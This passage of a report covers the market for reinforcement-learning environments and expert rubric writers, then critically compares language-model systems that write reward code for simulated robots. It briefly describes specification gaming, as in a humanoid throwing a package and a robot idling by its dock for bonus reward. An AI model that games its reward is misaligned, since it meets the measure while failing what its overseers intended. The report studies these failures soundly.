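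Difficulty also depends on the model. Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested mixing tasks the model never solves with tasks it solves 5% or 30% of the time, since some of the unsolved tasks become solvable as training continues. Once the model solves a task about 70% of the time, a developer may discard it. A task the model never solves may be impossible for anyone. One founder would accept such a task only if a second person had solved it without seeing the answer.

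Builders therefore have to keep making harder tasks. Jerry Wu, chief executive of the start-up Halluminate, estimates that environments must roughly double in complexity every six to eight months to stay useful for the best models, according to Inc. Russia. Wu has a commercial interest in this claim because Halluminate sells environments.

### Who builds the environments

Barber and Denain found four kinds of company that build environments. Specialised start-ups make them to sell to AI companies. Data firms such as Mercor, Surge AI, Handshake and Turing, which used to supply mostly human labels, now sell environments too. AI companies have their own teams to build them. Software companies also seem to help build environments around their own products, although the terms of these partnerships are mostly secret.

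Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 start-ups at the beginning of 2026. Almost all had fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. Some hire developers overseas to copy the screens of shopping and food-delivery sites, while others imitate office software such as Slack or Salesforce. These imitations can be combined, so a model might be halfway through a programming task when a simulated colleague messages it to ask for a change.

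The data firms' main advantage is a large existing workforce, which lets them staff a new project quickly. Scale AI was once among the largest, with revenue of more than $1.4 billion in 2024. After Meta invested in it and hired its chief executive, several of Meta's competitors mostly stopped using it, to avoid showing Meta what data they wanted. Training tasks reveal a company's plans because they describe what it wants its next model to do.

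Software companies know their own products best. Google can build tasks around its own documents, spreadsheets and maps, and it has records of how people use them. Barber and Denain mention partnerships between Anthropic and Benchling, which makes software for biologists, and between OpenAI and the commerce companies Shopify and Stripe. They think it likely that the partners often help create environments or tasks. Other companies resist, such as Amazon, which has blocked most AI agents from its site and sued the AI company Perplexity over a shopping tool.

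The work began with mathematics and programming, because their answers are easy to check, and has since spread to other fields. By early 2026, interviewees saw the fastest growth in office work, such as filing expense reports or updating customer records. These tasks are valuable to businesses, and many produce a result that software can check.

### What environments and tasks cost

Kourabi and Patel say a website copy costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds. The other prices below come from Barber and Denain's interviewees.

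| Item | Reported price |
|---|---|
| Simple copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| One task with its grader | Usually $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| A contract, according to one model developer's researcher | $300,000 to $500,000 |
| A contract, according to one start-up founder | Often $1 million or more a quarter |
| Exclusive use by one customer | Four to five times the non-exclusive price |

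Several people agreed on the price range for a task, and two founders independently gave the same figure for exclusive use. The price of a Slack copy comes from one person. These prices show why automatic methods are appealing. At $200 to $2,000 each, DeepSeek's 24,667 coding tasks would have cost about $5 million to $49 million.

Barber and Denain compare the price of a task with the amount a developer spends on computing for it during training, which Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) estimate at $2,400 in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*. They assume that one attempt produces 500,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and that a million tokens are worth $15, the price xAI charged customers for Grok 4. One attempt then costs $7.50, a group of 64 attempts costs $480, and using the task in five training runs costs $2,400.

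The $2,400 estimate was a forecast for about a year ahead. When Erdil and colleagues made it in August 2025, typical attempts were about 100,000 tokens long, so the same five runs would have cost $480. They argued that spending $100 on a task makes little sense if training on it costs $2,400, and predicted that AI companies would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task. Erdil and colleagues run Mechanize, which sells such tasks.

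Their calculation shows that a faulty task wastes expensive computing, but a good task doesn't have to be expensive. Tests taken from GitHub are cheap and come from real programming work. A few months later, Barber and Denain's interviewees gave prices that were mostly below the predicted level, though well above $100.

Total spending on environments is large but much smaller than spending on computing. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over a year, compared with a projected $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026. Anthropic's actual spending may have been different.

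### Buying, building in-house and sharing

One founder told Barber and Denain that AI companies were doing substantially more of this work themselves. An AI company that builds its own tasks avoids paying a supplier's profit margin and keeps its training priorities secret. In some fields, such as AI research, its employees are also the experts. OpenAI has been building an internal data team to reduce its reliance on Surge, Mercor and Handshake, according to Kourabi and Patel, and xAI has hired its own tutors since it was founded. In-house work can still involve contractors. OpenAI, for example, has an internal platform for them called Feather.

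Kourabi and Patel believed that Anthropic was working with more than a dozen environment companies, often as their first customer, and that it required most of them to use the same technical format. This makes suppliers easier to replace and should lower prices.

Later evidence does not suggest that in-house teams are driving suppliers out of business. Scale AI said in February 2026 that nearly half of its new training-data projects involved RL environments. In July, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026) reported that Bespoke's backers included people who work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In October, *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* (Shao, 2026) reported that four leading American AI companies were customers of Halluminate, which makes environments for finance. Wu puts Halluminate's annualised revenue above $50 million, or more than $5 million per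 employee. Spending on outside suppliers and in-house teams may both be growing because total spending is growing so quickly.

Suppliers are also merging. Deeptune, which builds environments that simulate workplaces, raised $43 million in March 2026. Four months later it agreed to sell itself to Mercor, which finds experts to write tasks for such environments.

Most commercial environments are secret, but some collections are open. The start-up Prime Intellect runs the Environments Hub, where people can publish environments for anyone to use, and pays bounties for ones it wants. The bounties have covered well-known benchmarks, textbook questions and a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Outside researchers can read the graders in an open collection, but not those in an environment sold exclusively to one AI company.

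### What the experts do

To build graders for office work and professional advice, engineers need people who know what a good result looks like. Kourabi and Patel describe contractors who design tasks, write reference solutions, specify how to score answers and sometimes grade the answers themselves.

Different people often write a rubric, review it and score answers with it. *You Could Be Next* (Dzieza, 2026), a feature for The Verge and New York Magazine, describes interviews with more than 30 workers. Some wrote a prompt, an ideal answer and a rubric. Others reviewed the rubrics, used them to score a chatbot's answers, or wrote out the reasoning behind an ideal answer as if the chatbot were thinking aloud. One group could spend several hours on a task before passing it to the next.

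AI companies sometimes want only prompts that their current model fails. Workers call these prompts stumpers, and they are hard to write because models fail in unexpected places. A model that can answer advanced physics questions may still tell someone to change between train lines that don't connect. One worker with a master's degree in linguistics used to submit three or four rubrics a week, but by late 2025 he struggled to submit even one because the model kept answering correctly.

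For longer tasks, Mercor asks groups of lawyers, bankers or consultants to act as a team in an invented company. They write a hundred or more emails, notes, forecasts and presentations, which become the environment. Another team then writes tasks and rubrics for a model working inside that company. Mercor advertised this kind of work under the title *AI Training Scenario Designer*, offering $30 to $80 an hour and requiring an undergraduate degree and two years of professional experience.

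In August 2026, Halluminate published a test of 88 finance tasks based on real company acquisitions. People who work in the field wrote and checked the tasks. In one, the model had to revise a contract using 160 files, 21 emails and the minutes of four meetings. The terms of the deal changed during the task, so the model had to find the latest instructions. An engineer without experience of such deals would struggle to write this task or to recognise a correct revision. The company reported that the best of seven leading models scored 51% on average across the test.

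Experts do not always agree on what is good. Mercor hired comedians from the *Harvard Lampoon*, a student humour magazine, to write rubrics that would make a model funnier. Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, told CNN that this was difficult because people find different things funny (Gold, *This doctor is training AI to do her job*). He thought the company needed experts on humour in each region. Regional experts would make each rubric more consistent, but someone would still have to decide whose humour to reward.

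### How many experts there are and how companies choose them

Most figures for the size of the workforce come from the data firms. Mercor told Fortune (2026) that it hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, 80% of them in the United States. Foody later put its network at more than 100,000, according to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*. Scale AI claims to have more than 700,000 people with degrees. Networks include people who have no work at the moment, and adding these figures together would count many people twice because one person can belong to several networks.

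Foody told CNN that Mercor hires most often in software engineering, followed by finance, medicine and law. Mercor and its competitors have also advertised for chefs, police sergeants, wildlife scientists and experts in teenage humour. The share of experts is growing on some older platforms too. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that experts made up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British service for data work, in October 2026.

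Mercor first screens workers through an application and a video interview conducted by an AI system, which its staff then review. According to a profile by Contrary Research, the research arm of an investment firm, the interview lasts about 20 minutes, and the company had assessed 468,000 applicants by February 2025. An automated interview costs the company very little, so it has no reason to limit the number of applicants. The AI interviewer asked one worker, whom Dzieza calls Katya, specific questions about her CV, but she got only three of the dozens of projects she applied for.

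### What the work pays

Mercor's website gives its average pay as $111 an hour, and Foody has said it is about $125. Mercor's summary of data from job sites puts the average for all AI trainers at $31. All three figures come from Mercor, which is trying to recruit people.

*The AI Training Rate Card*, from the independent job board AITraining.jobs, compared the rates that platforms advertised between 7 November and 4 December 2026. The table gives the highest and lowest median rates that any platform offered in each field.

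| Field | Highest median rate per hour | Lowest median rate per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) |

Pay differs partly because the platforms recruit in different countries. But even among roles open to US residents, the best-paying platform typically offered more than four times as much as the worst-paying one for the same kind of work. The highest figures in news reports are unusual offers. Recruiters advertised up to $400 an hour for civil rights lawyers in October 2026, and Surge offered up to $1,000 for the heads of start-ups in 2025, as Slashdot's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, notes.

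Advertised rates don't show how many hours a person gets. Fortune found that some Mercor contractors worked ten hours a week and others 40 or more. A playwright told Dzieza about earning $10,000 a month. Others waited weeks for work, or found that the rate had fallen when a project resumed. In one case, about 5,000 people were tagging Instagram videos for Meta at $21 an hour when Mercor ended the project and invited them to do the same job for $16. The new rate was below the minimum wage in some states, including California, where some of them lived.

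*Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* predicted a move away from large numbers of low-paid contractors towards full-time experts. In *Is 'Sweatshop Data' Really Over?* (2025), Perrigo, TIME's technology correspondent, doubted a similar claim that low-paid data work was ending. Evidence from 2026 suggests his doubt was justified. High-paid work has grown, but most of it is temporary, and the $16 jobs are on the same platform.

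### Monitoring, secrecy and sudden endings

Mercor requires contractors to install time-tracking software. A spokeswoman said the software checks that people are working during paid hours and not using AI to do the job, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article. Workers told Dzieza that the program, called Insightful, recorded everything they did on their computers and that the company could deduct time it classed as unproductive. One man said he read instructions with the tracker off and worked unpaid when he exceeded the target time, because he had seen people disappear from the project after admitting they were slow.

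Contractors rarely know whose model they are training. Managers refer to the AI company as "the client", and projects have code names. Under one Mercor agreement, workers could describe their job only in general terms, such as providing expertise to improve a model for an AI company. Workers who discover the customer's name are not allowed to tell even their colleagues. Suppliers may know little more. One founder told Barber and Denain that it was hard to say how customers used the environments.

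The secrecy can affect rubrics. A physician writing one without knowing whether the model will advise patients or help other physicians has to guess how much it should explain and when it should send someone to hospital. Matthew McMullen, an executive with about a decade in the industry, argued that secrecy also weakens the workers' position, because people who cannot prove what they have done cannot demand higher pay for their experience.

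Work can stop without warning. Mercor paused Katya's first project two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later. Ruth Fowler, a screenwriter, wrote in an account excerpted by Longreads (2026) that four platforms hired her for seven projects and dismissed her from all of them between February and April 2026. A Mercor spokeswoman told Dzieza that contract work can pause or end at any time as a customer's needs change, and that many of those who complained had expected it to be like a full-time job.

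People throughout the industry gave Dzieza a similar explanation for these stops. An AI company finds that its model is weak at chemistry and orders data from chemists. It pauses the order while it trains the model on the first batch, then changes the instructions, asks only for organic chemists or chooses another supplier. The testing step of reward design therefore determines whether a chemist has work the next week. Data firms keep more people available than they need, and can afford to because these people are independent contractors, who receive no paid leave, health insurance or overtime pay. Workers filed three class-action lawsuits against Mercor in the six months before March 2026, claiming that it controlled them closely enough to make them employees.

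Dzieza's interviewees mostly used pseudonyms and were not a random sample, and unhappy workers may have been more willing to talk. But the company confirms the monitoring and the unpredictable contracts, so the dispute is over whether they are fair. Only the workers' accounts support the claim that people lost work for being slow. Some experts describe the job favourably. Alice Chiao, an emergency physician who used to teach at Stanford, told CNN that she trains models for Mercor to make their medical answers accurate and safe.

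Poor working conditions can also lower the quality of the rewards. One retail specialist's time limit for writing each stumper fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. She turned off the tracker and used two chatbots for ideas and a third to make the result sound more human. A researcher at a model developer told Barber and Denain that stopping contractors from using language models was one of the hardest parts of managing them. The rewards may therefore be based on a chatbot's judgement even when an AI company has paid for an expert's.

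### Rubrics written by experts and by models

Some developers use models to write rubrics. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel expected model-written rubrics to improve, but reported that people still wrote most rubrics and that AI companies preferred data made by people.

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Scale AI tested rubrics written by a language model. They gave the model a question and a reference answer, and asked it to write 7 to 20 criteria. The model labelled each criterion as essential (weight 1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) or a pitfall to avoid (0.9). The weights were fixed, so people chose four numbers for the whole project, and the model decided which one applied to each criterion. A model judge scored the answers, and GRPO used the scores to train a language model with 7 billion parameters.

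On HealthBench, the best rubric-trained model scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than a model trained with a judge that rated each answer on a scale. This suggests that breaking a judgement into specific criteria helps even when no expert writes them. In some versions, the judge read the rubric and gave one overall score instead of adding up fixed weights, and this often worked at least as well. The exact weights may matter less when a judge can detect that an answer omits something essential.

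The researchers also compared model-written rubrics with the ones physicians wrote for HealthBench. Training on rubrics that a model wrote using a reference answer gave results close to training on the physicians' rubrics. Rubrics written without a reference answer did worse, so much of the benefit of expertise seems to have come from that answer. A developer would still need a physician to write it, but could save money because writing one good answer may take less time than writing a dozen weighted criteria.

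The comparison involved only one small model in one field, medicine, which is well covered in language models' training data. The final test also scored answers against physicians' rubrics, so the researchers still needed experts to evaluate the results. Doing without experts might work less well for a task like the acquisition contract in Halluminate's test, where the relevant knowledge is rarely published.

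A model can also write criteria by studying mistakes. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues showed a language model several answers of varying quality to the same request and asked it to list the ways an answer could fail. They scored new answers against the list with a model judge, and with short programs for criteria that code can check. Training a model on these scores improved its results on all five of their tests of instruction following and general helpfulness. They did not compare the checklists with ones written by domain experts, and most everyday requests need less specialised knowledge than a medical question.

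Such a list may omit mistakes that none of the sample answers make. In the fever example, a model given only answers that recommend medical care might write criteria about tone and completeness but leave out the most important one, which is whether the answer recommends medical care. A physician would include it from experience, even if every sample answer already met it.

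## Reward functions written or discovered by algorithms

Since 2023, researchers have used language models to write reward code for simulated robots. Software trains a robot on each version of the reward, and the language model revises the code based on the results. Other algorithms find a reward by numerical search or use a language model's evaluations as the reward. All of these methods automate work in the second, third and fourth of the five steps, but they still need some measure of success to tell a good reward from a bad one. People usually supply that measure. Without it, a system can learn the wrong thing while its reward keeps rising.

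### How Eureka writes a reward

In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) automated the trial-and-error loop with the language model GPT-4. A script first extracts the part of the simulator's source code that lists the state variables, such as positions and speeds, and leaves out any existing reward. GPT-4 receives this code, a description of the task and some general advice on writing rewards, then writes 16 candidate reward functions. Some contain errors and won't run, but for every task in the study, at least one of the first 16 ran.

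In Eureka, a learning algorithm trains a policy on each candidate reward function, and software measures each policy with the task metric. The best candidate goes back to GPT-4 with a summary of how each reward term and the task metric changed during training. GPT-4 then writes 16 revised versions, and the cycle repeats. Each search had five rounds, and the researchers ran five separate searches per task, so Eureka could try 400 reward functions (5 × 16 × 5) before returning one.

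The summary helps show why a reward failed, which a single score cannot do. If one term stays flat throughout training, for example, the agent is not learning to affect it, and GPT-4 can rescale or replace that term. When the researchers gave GPT-4 only the task metric, the average score on one set of tasks fell by 28.6%.

In one published example, a robot hand has to turn an object to a target orientation. An early version of the reward added the distance d between the object and the nearest fingertip, so it paid the hand for staying away. An edit replaced d with exp(−10d), which is 1 when the fingertip reaches the object and falls to 0.37 at a distance of 0.1. Another edit added a penalty for turning the object faster than 0.5:

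penalty = 0.2 × exp(−5 × (speed − 0.5)).

This penalty falls from 0.2 just above the limit to 0.016 at a speed of 1, so the hand can avoid most of it by spinning the object faster. The term's name, "angular velocity penalty", suggests that spinning faster would increase the penalty. Eureka keeps whichever function produces the best policy and does not check whether each term does what its name suggests, so a term can stay in the reward even if it has the opposite effect.

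### What people still supply

Eureka runs without human help, but people first build the simulator and choose which variables its code exposes. They also write the task description, which Ma and colleagues took from the benchmark where possible, and choose the learning algorithm and its settings.

Most importantly, people write Eureka's task metric. For a task in which one robot hand passes an object to another, the metric is 1 if the object ends up within 0.03 of its target and 0 otherwise. For a running humanoid, it is forward speed. Eureka searches for a reward that is easier to learn from than the metric and leads to a high score on it. Singh, Lewis and Barto described the same arrangement, with a fixed fitness function and a search over rewards, but in Eureka a language model proposes the candidates.

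People also planned the demonstration in which a simulated five-fingered hand spins a pen. The researchers first trained the hand to turn the pen to random orientations, then to follow the sequence of orientations that makes up a spin. The hand could not complete a single spin when it was trained with the same Eureka reward but only one of these stages.

### Twenty-nine tasks against human rewards

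Ma and colleagues compared Eureka with human-written rewards on 29 simulated tasks. Nine came from Isaac Gym, an NVIDIA simulator, and 20 from a benchmark in which two robot hands work together. The reinforcement learning researchers who designed the tasks wrote the human rewards, which came with the benchmarks.

Ma and colleagues report that Eureka outperformed the human rewards on 83% of the tasks, but that figure appears to include ties. They also report that Eureka matched or beat the human reward on all nine Isaac Gym tasks and on 15 of the 20 two-handed tasks, which makes 24 of 29, or 83%.

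They also report an average improvement of 52% on a normalised scale:

score = (Eureka's result − sparse result) / |human result − sparse result|.

The sparse result comes from training directly on the task metric. If this training produces a speed of 2, while the human reward produces 6 and Eureka's produces 8, then Eureka's score is (8 − 2)/(6 − 2) = 1.5, which means its gain over the sparse result is 50% larger than the human reward's. Before averaging, the researchers limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 so that a few extreme results could not dominate.

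Eureka was at a disadvantage in the comparison because earlier researchers had tuned the learning algorithm's settings to suit the human rewards. But it also had an advantage, because it could test hundreds of reward functions against the same metric that later decided the comparison, while the human designers did not get a similar number of new attempts. The result is good evidence that Eureka can improve on the rewards in a benchmark, but it doesn't show how Eureka would compare with an expert who had the same computing budget.

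Eureka also depended on its search. Its first reward functions did worse on average than the human-written ones and overtook them only after several rounds of training and revision. Generating 32 functions at once gave worse results than generating 16 and then revising the best of them.

### What human feedback changed

In the first of two tests of human help, Ma and colleagues gave Eureka a human-written reward in place of its own first attempt. On all the tasks they selected for this test, the result was better than either the human reward or Eureka alone, even when the human reward was poor. They suggest that people usually know which variables matter but are less good at combining them. This fits the study by Booth and colleagues, in which participants could rank the states sensibly but chose reward values that added up badly.

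In the second, a person watched a simulated humanoid run and described in everyday language what was wrong. This description replaced the automatic summary, and GPT-4 wrote one new reward at a time instead of 16. Twenty students who had not worked on the project then compared videos of the result with videos of the best runner from the automatic search. A large majority preferred the runner trained with human feedback, although it was slower. Its gait was more stable, a part of the goal that the person had supplied and that the task metric, forward speed, did not measure.

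Text2Reward, a method from the same period, builds this kind of feedback into the process. A language model writes the reward code, an algorithm trains a policy, and a person can watch the behaviour and ask for changes. The person is then doing the fourth and fifth steps, which takes time on every round but doesn't require a task metric that captures everything the person wants. *The End of Reward Engineering* (Su, Sun and Yu, 2026) reports that Text2Reward succeeded more than 94% of the time on new movement tasks.

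### Searching more efficiently

Eureka keeps only the best reward function from each round and discards the information from the rest. Two systems from 2026 are designed to make better use of past attempts.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, arrange the attempts as a tree, in which each reward function branches off from an earlier one. They use Monte Carlo tree search, a method familiar from game-playing programs, to decide which function to develop next. Leaving out one term, the formula is

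priority = value + λ × √(2 ln(N + 1) / n),

where the value reflects the task metric on a scale from 0 to 1, n is how often the search has visited this branch, and N is how often it has visited the parent. Suppose N is 20, λ is 0.2, and branch A has a value of 0.8 after ten visits while branch B has 0.5 after one. Their priorities are 0.96 and 0.99, so the search tries B. Later in the search, λ is smaller. At 0.05 the priorities are 0.84 and 0.62, and the search returns to A.

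The omitted term is the language model's own estimate of how likely a reward is to produce expert behaviour. It helps early on, when almost every candidate scores close to zero on the task metric. Its influence shrinks with λ as the search goes on, so measured results matter more.

*MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) saves individual reward terms, called modules. The language model can add, delete, modify or rewrite a module. Each module's weight depends partly on the language model's assessment and partly on how closely the module's reward rose and fell with the task metric during training. This correlation is an imperfect guide, because a term can rise with performance without causing it. If every version in a round does much worse than the best so far, the system goes back to the previous set of modules.

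### One cabinet and the average score

Both systems reportedly outperform Eureka by a large margin. Gao and colleagues tested Eureka and RF-Agent on seven Isaac Gym tasks, using a scale on which 1 matches the performance of human-designed rewards. With GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap language model, Eureka averaged 0.63 and RF-Agent 1.70. With the larger GPT-4o, Eureka averaged 2.00 and RF-Agent 2.68. Eureka's advantage over human designers therefore depends on the language model that writes the code.

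Liu and colleagues then compared all three systems, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash to write the rewards and giving each system 80 or 81 training runs per task. They report that MLREF scored 25.2% higher than the next-best system on the same seven tasks. Most of the difference comes from one task, in which a robot arm opens a cabinet. The arm succeeded 11% of the time when trained with the human reward and 4% with the sparse reward, and the normalised score divides by the difference, 0.07. With MLREF it succeeded 99.7% of the time, which gives a score of (0.997 − 0.04)/0.07 = 13.7 for that task. Liu and colleagues did not apply the cap of 3 that Ma and colleagues had used.

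The last column below recalculates the averages from the published results without the cabinet.

| System | Average over seven tasks | Average without the cabinet |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 2.14 | 1.64 |
| RF-Agent | 2.63 | 1.49 |
| MLREF | 3.29 | 1.56 |

Eureka ranks first if the cabinet task is excluded. MLREF solved that task, on which the other systems were unreliable, but its lead there is not evidence that it writes better rewards in general.

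Results on the ten two-handed tasks were similar. MLREF had the highest average success rate, at 71%, compared with 66% for Eureka and 65% for RF-Agent, but it was best on only two of the ten. Across all 17 tasks, Eureka had the best result on eight, MLREF on six and RF-Agent on three. Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between training runs. For example, on a task where one hand turns an object, MLREF averaged 11.75 with a standard deviation of 9.69.

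These scores are also a poor guide to how far the systems surpass people. Liu and colleagues took the human results from the RF-Agent paper instead of training on the human rewards again. When the task was to make a four-legged robot run, Eureka scored 5.77 in the RF-Agent paper and 12.35 in their own, so the language model or the training setup probably made a large difference. When Liu and colleagues changed only the language model, from DeepSeek-V4-Flash to GPT-4o, MLREF's success at opening a bottle fell from 98.7% to 4.1%.

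### Rewards revised from video

A better search cannot help if the task metric omits something important. Lee and colleagues found that Eureka could complete a task while ignoring part of the instruction. In the package-pushing task mentioned earlier, the metric checked only whether the package arrived, and Eureka's reward produced a humanoid that threw the package to the target instead of keeping contact with it.

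The Reward Design Agent uses GPT-5 to divide an instruction into smaller tasks, write the rewards and examine videos of the trained robot. GPT-5 scores each part from 0 to 1, explains what went wrong and revises the reward. In one round, a humanoid robot leaned its chest against a package instead of using both hands. The revised reward multiplied the credit for moving the package by the lower of the two hand-contact scores, so the robot gets no credit for moving it if either hand scores 0.

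A different language model, GPT-4.1, rated how well the final videos matched the instructions. The benchmarks' own checks measured success.

| Reward | Robot arm: match | Robot arm: success | Humanoid: match | Humanoid: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Design Agent | 0.95 | 90% | 0.70 | 42% |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 87% | 0.47 | 52% |
| Human-written | 0.68 | 74% | 0.16 or 0.25 | 5% or 8% |

The paper's chart and text give different figures for the human-written rewards on the humanoid tasks, so the table includes both. The rewards did badly by either figure. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the human designers, though, because the humanoid benchmark had no written instructions, and the designers had never tried to satisfy the ones Lee and colleagues wrote for it.

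The Reward Design Agent followed instructions better than Eureka but completed fewer of the humanoid tasks. In a basketball task, the rewards for catching the ball discouraged the robot from throwing it. Human raters did not check the match scores. The same company made both the model that guided the search and the model that judged the results.

### Trots, canters and a real robot

*ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) compared revising rewards based on video with other methods on seven kinds of movement, using human raters for three and a physical robot for one. ROOT records every reward it has tried, along with the resulting policy and notes on how that policy behaved. Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposes a change, criticises it and chooses the next experiment, while Gemini 3.1 Pro describes the videos.

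The researchers measured the results in two ways. A program used the simulator's data to calculate how accurately the robot performed the requested movement, with a different formula for each group of movements. Three other models then rated the behaviour in the videos from 1 to 5.

| Method | Trot: accuracy | Trot: rating | Canter: accuracy | Canter: rating | Crab walk: accuracy | Crab walk: rating |
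|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 79.6% | 4.67 | 0.8% | 2.78 | 1.8% | 2.56 |
| Text2Reward | 78.1% | 4.50 | 67.8% | 2.72 | 65.2% | 2.72 |
| LAPP | 0.0% | 3.94 | 70.8% | 3.22 | 31.2% | 3.39 |
| ROOT | 86.8% | 4.67 | 70.5% | 3.61 | 47.7% | 4.44 |

LAPP learns a reward from a language model's preferences between recorded runs. It normally adds this learned reward to a hand-written one, but Sadikoglu and colleagues removed the hand-written reward for their comparison.

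Eureka produced a good trot but almost no canter, a three-beat gait in which one hind leg leads. ROOT did well on the trot, the canter and the crab walk, although Text2Reward was more accurate on the crab walk and LAPP was slightly more accurate on the canter. The researchers measured variation by testing one selected policy several times. They did not repeat the whole search, so a second search with the same method might have given quite different results.

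Human raters watched pairs of videos of the canter and of two movements by Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. When they had a preference, they chose ROOT in 51% to 63% of comparisons. The lower figure is close to an even split, so the raters saw a smaller difference between the methods than the models' ratings suggest.

For the physical test, the researchers put the trotting policy on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, without further training. They compared it with the manufacturer's controller and with a policy trained on a hand-written reward, using seven or eight trials of each. ROOT's policy had the most regular stepping rhythm, and it moved the robot's joints less abruptly than the manufacturer's controller did. The manufacturer's controller synchronised diagonal pairs of legs more closely. The robot walked only in straight lines at up to 0.6 metres per second, and the trials did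 not test turning, rough ground or recovery from a push.

People had also decided much of the reward's structure in advance. For the trot, the prompt required the language model to include terms for body orientation, body height, each foot's time in the air, the pattern of foot contacts and the spacing between the feet. Several of these closely resemble terms in the Go1 reward that Dowdy and Chagas Vaz wrote by hand. The real-robot result is therefore evidence that a language model can fill in a human outline, not that it can design a walking reward from scratch.

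### What a search costs

Each candidate reward usually needs its own training run, so the main cost is computing and not the language model.

| System | Language model | Rewards tried per task | What selects the best reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka | GPT-4 | 80 per search, five searches | Task metric |
| RF-Agent | GPT-4o-mini or GPT-4o | 80 or 512 | Task metric |
| MLREF | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 81 | Task metric |
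| Reward Design Agent | GPT-5 | 20 or 40 per search | GPT-5's scores from video |
| ROOT | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | A set budget | Descriptions of the videos |

Ma and colleagues ran each Eureka search in less than a day on eight A100 graphics cards, which is at most 192 card-hours per search, or 960 for five. Su and colleagues put the cost of a GPT-4 call at 1 to 10 cents, so 80 calls would cost at most $8.

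Trying fewer reward functions saves money but can make the results much worse. On two difficult tasks, Lee and colleagues found that the Reward Design Agent succeeded 20% of the time when it wrote one reward function per round and 100% of the time when it wrote eight. Another system, CARD, avoids some of the training by having a language model judge recorded behaviour. In tests by Sadikoglu and colleagues, CARD needed far less computing than ROOT but followed the instructions less well. ROOT needed less computing than Eureka on both tasks where they compared the two.

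This kind of search suits simulated robots because a training run is short and a failure does no damage. Trying 80 rewards would take much longer with a physical robot or a large language model, and a failure could damage the robot.

### The claim that reward engineering is ending

In January 2026, Su and colleagues argued that writing reward functions by hand is "approaching obsolescence". They focus mainly on systems in which several agents work together, such as warehouse robots assembling furniture. Rewards are especially hard to design for such systems. If two robots lift a tabletop, the designer has to decide how much credit each one gets, and each robot's best behaviour changes as the other learns.

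Under one proposal, people describe the goal in ordinary language and a language model turns it into a reward. A phrase such as "collaborate efficiently" covers sharing work, avoiding collisions and recovering from mistakes, but a weighted sum of a few terms may miss some of these. The language model could also revise the reward when it detects unwanted behaviour, and managers or safety officers could read the objective without understanding the code.

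Their evidence comes mostly from other people's work with single agents. They cite Eureka's results and CARD, and acknowledge that direct demonstrations with several agents are limited. They proposed five experiments to test their claims, including a comparison of language models with human reward designers, but had not run them.

Eureka supports only part of the argument that ordinary language can replace numerical specifications written by people. Its language model replaced the person who chooses the reward's terms and weights, and often did the job better. But its first attempts were worse than the human-written rewards, although Su and colleagues credit it with success on the first attempt. Eureka overtook the human-written rewards by testing hundreds of candidates against a numerical measure that people had written, so it still depended on that kind of specification.

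The systems that judge videos against a written instruction come closer to the proposal. They can detect faults that the task metric ignores, such as a thrown package or a dragging leg. Yet the three models that rated ROOT and competing methods gave LAPP's trot 3.94 out of 5 when its measured accuracy was zero. The accuracy measure multiplies scores for staying upright, keeping to the commanded speed, coordinating the feet and moving smoothly, so a zero on any one makes the result zero. Without that hand-written measure, the researchers might have counted the trot as a reasonable success.

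Su and colleagues acknowledge several of these problems. A language model can write a reward that is plausible but dangerous, and a phrase like "agents should cooperate" could mean sharing resources, helping one another or just keeping out of the way. They suggest that people approve changes to rewards where safety matters. People would then still handle the first and fifth steps, and part of the fourth whenever the automatic judge can't be trusted. On the 2026 evidence, algorithms are increasingly writing and tuning reward code for simulated robots, while people still specify what counts as success.

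### Evolved rewards

Algorithms could search for reward functions before language models could write them. In an evolutionary search, a program starts with a set of reward functions, trains an agent on each and measures each agent's performance with the task metric. It keeps the best functions, makes small random changes to them and repeats the process. Ma and colleagues say the earlier evolutionary methods could only adjust numbers within a template people had written. A language model can also add a new kind of term or change a formula, and it makes informed guesses instead of random changes.

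The charging robot from the first section shows why the search needs an outside measure. Suppose the program tries bonuses of 0, 0.005 and 0.02 for each step beside the dock, with a discount factor of 0.99. If the measure is the number of times the robot docks, the program rejects 0.02, because a robot trained with that bonus learns to wait beside the dock forever. If the program instead compares the return that each robot earns under its own reward, the robot with the 0.02 bonus wins with a return of 2, while the other two dock and earn 1. A bonus of 0.2 would score even higher, so this comparison favours larger bonuses even when they stop the robot from docking.

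### Rewards learned by meta-gradient

Evolutionary search uses only the result of training to score a reward function. A meta-gradient method calculates how a small change in the reward would alter what the agent learns next, and how that would affect the task metric, so it can adjust the reward during a single training run. The learned part is often called an intrinsic reward because it comes from inside the learning system and not from the task. Sorg, Singh and Lewis applied the same basic idea to a planning agent, with an algorithm that adjusts the agent's reward while the agent runs.

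Let θ (theta) stand for the settings of the policy and η (eta) for those of the intrinsic reward. The agent first takes a learning step on the intrinsic reward:

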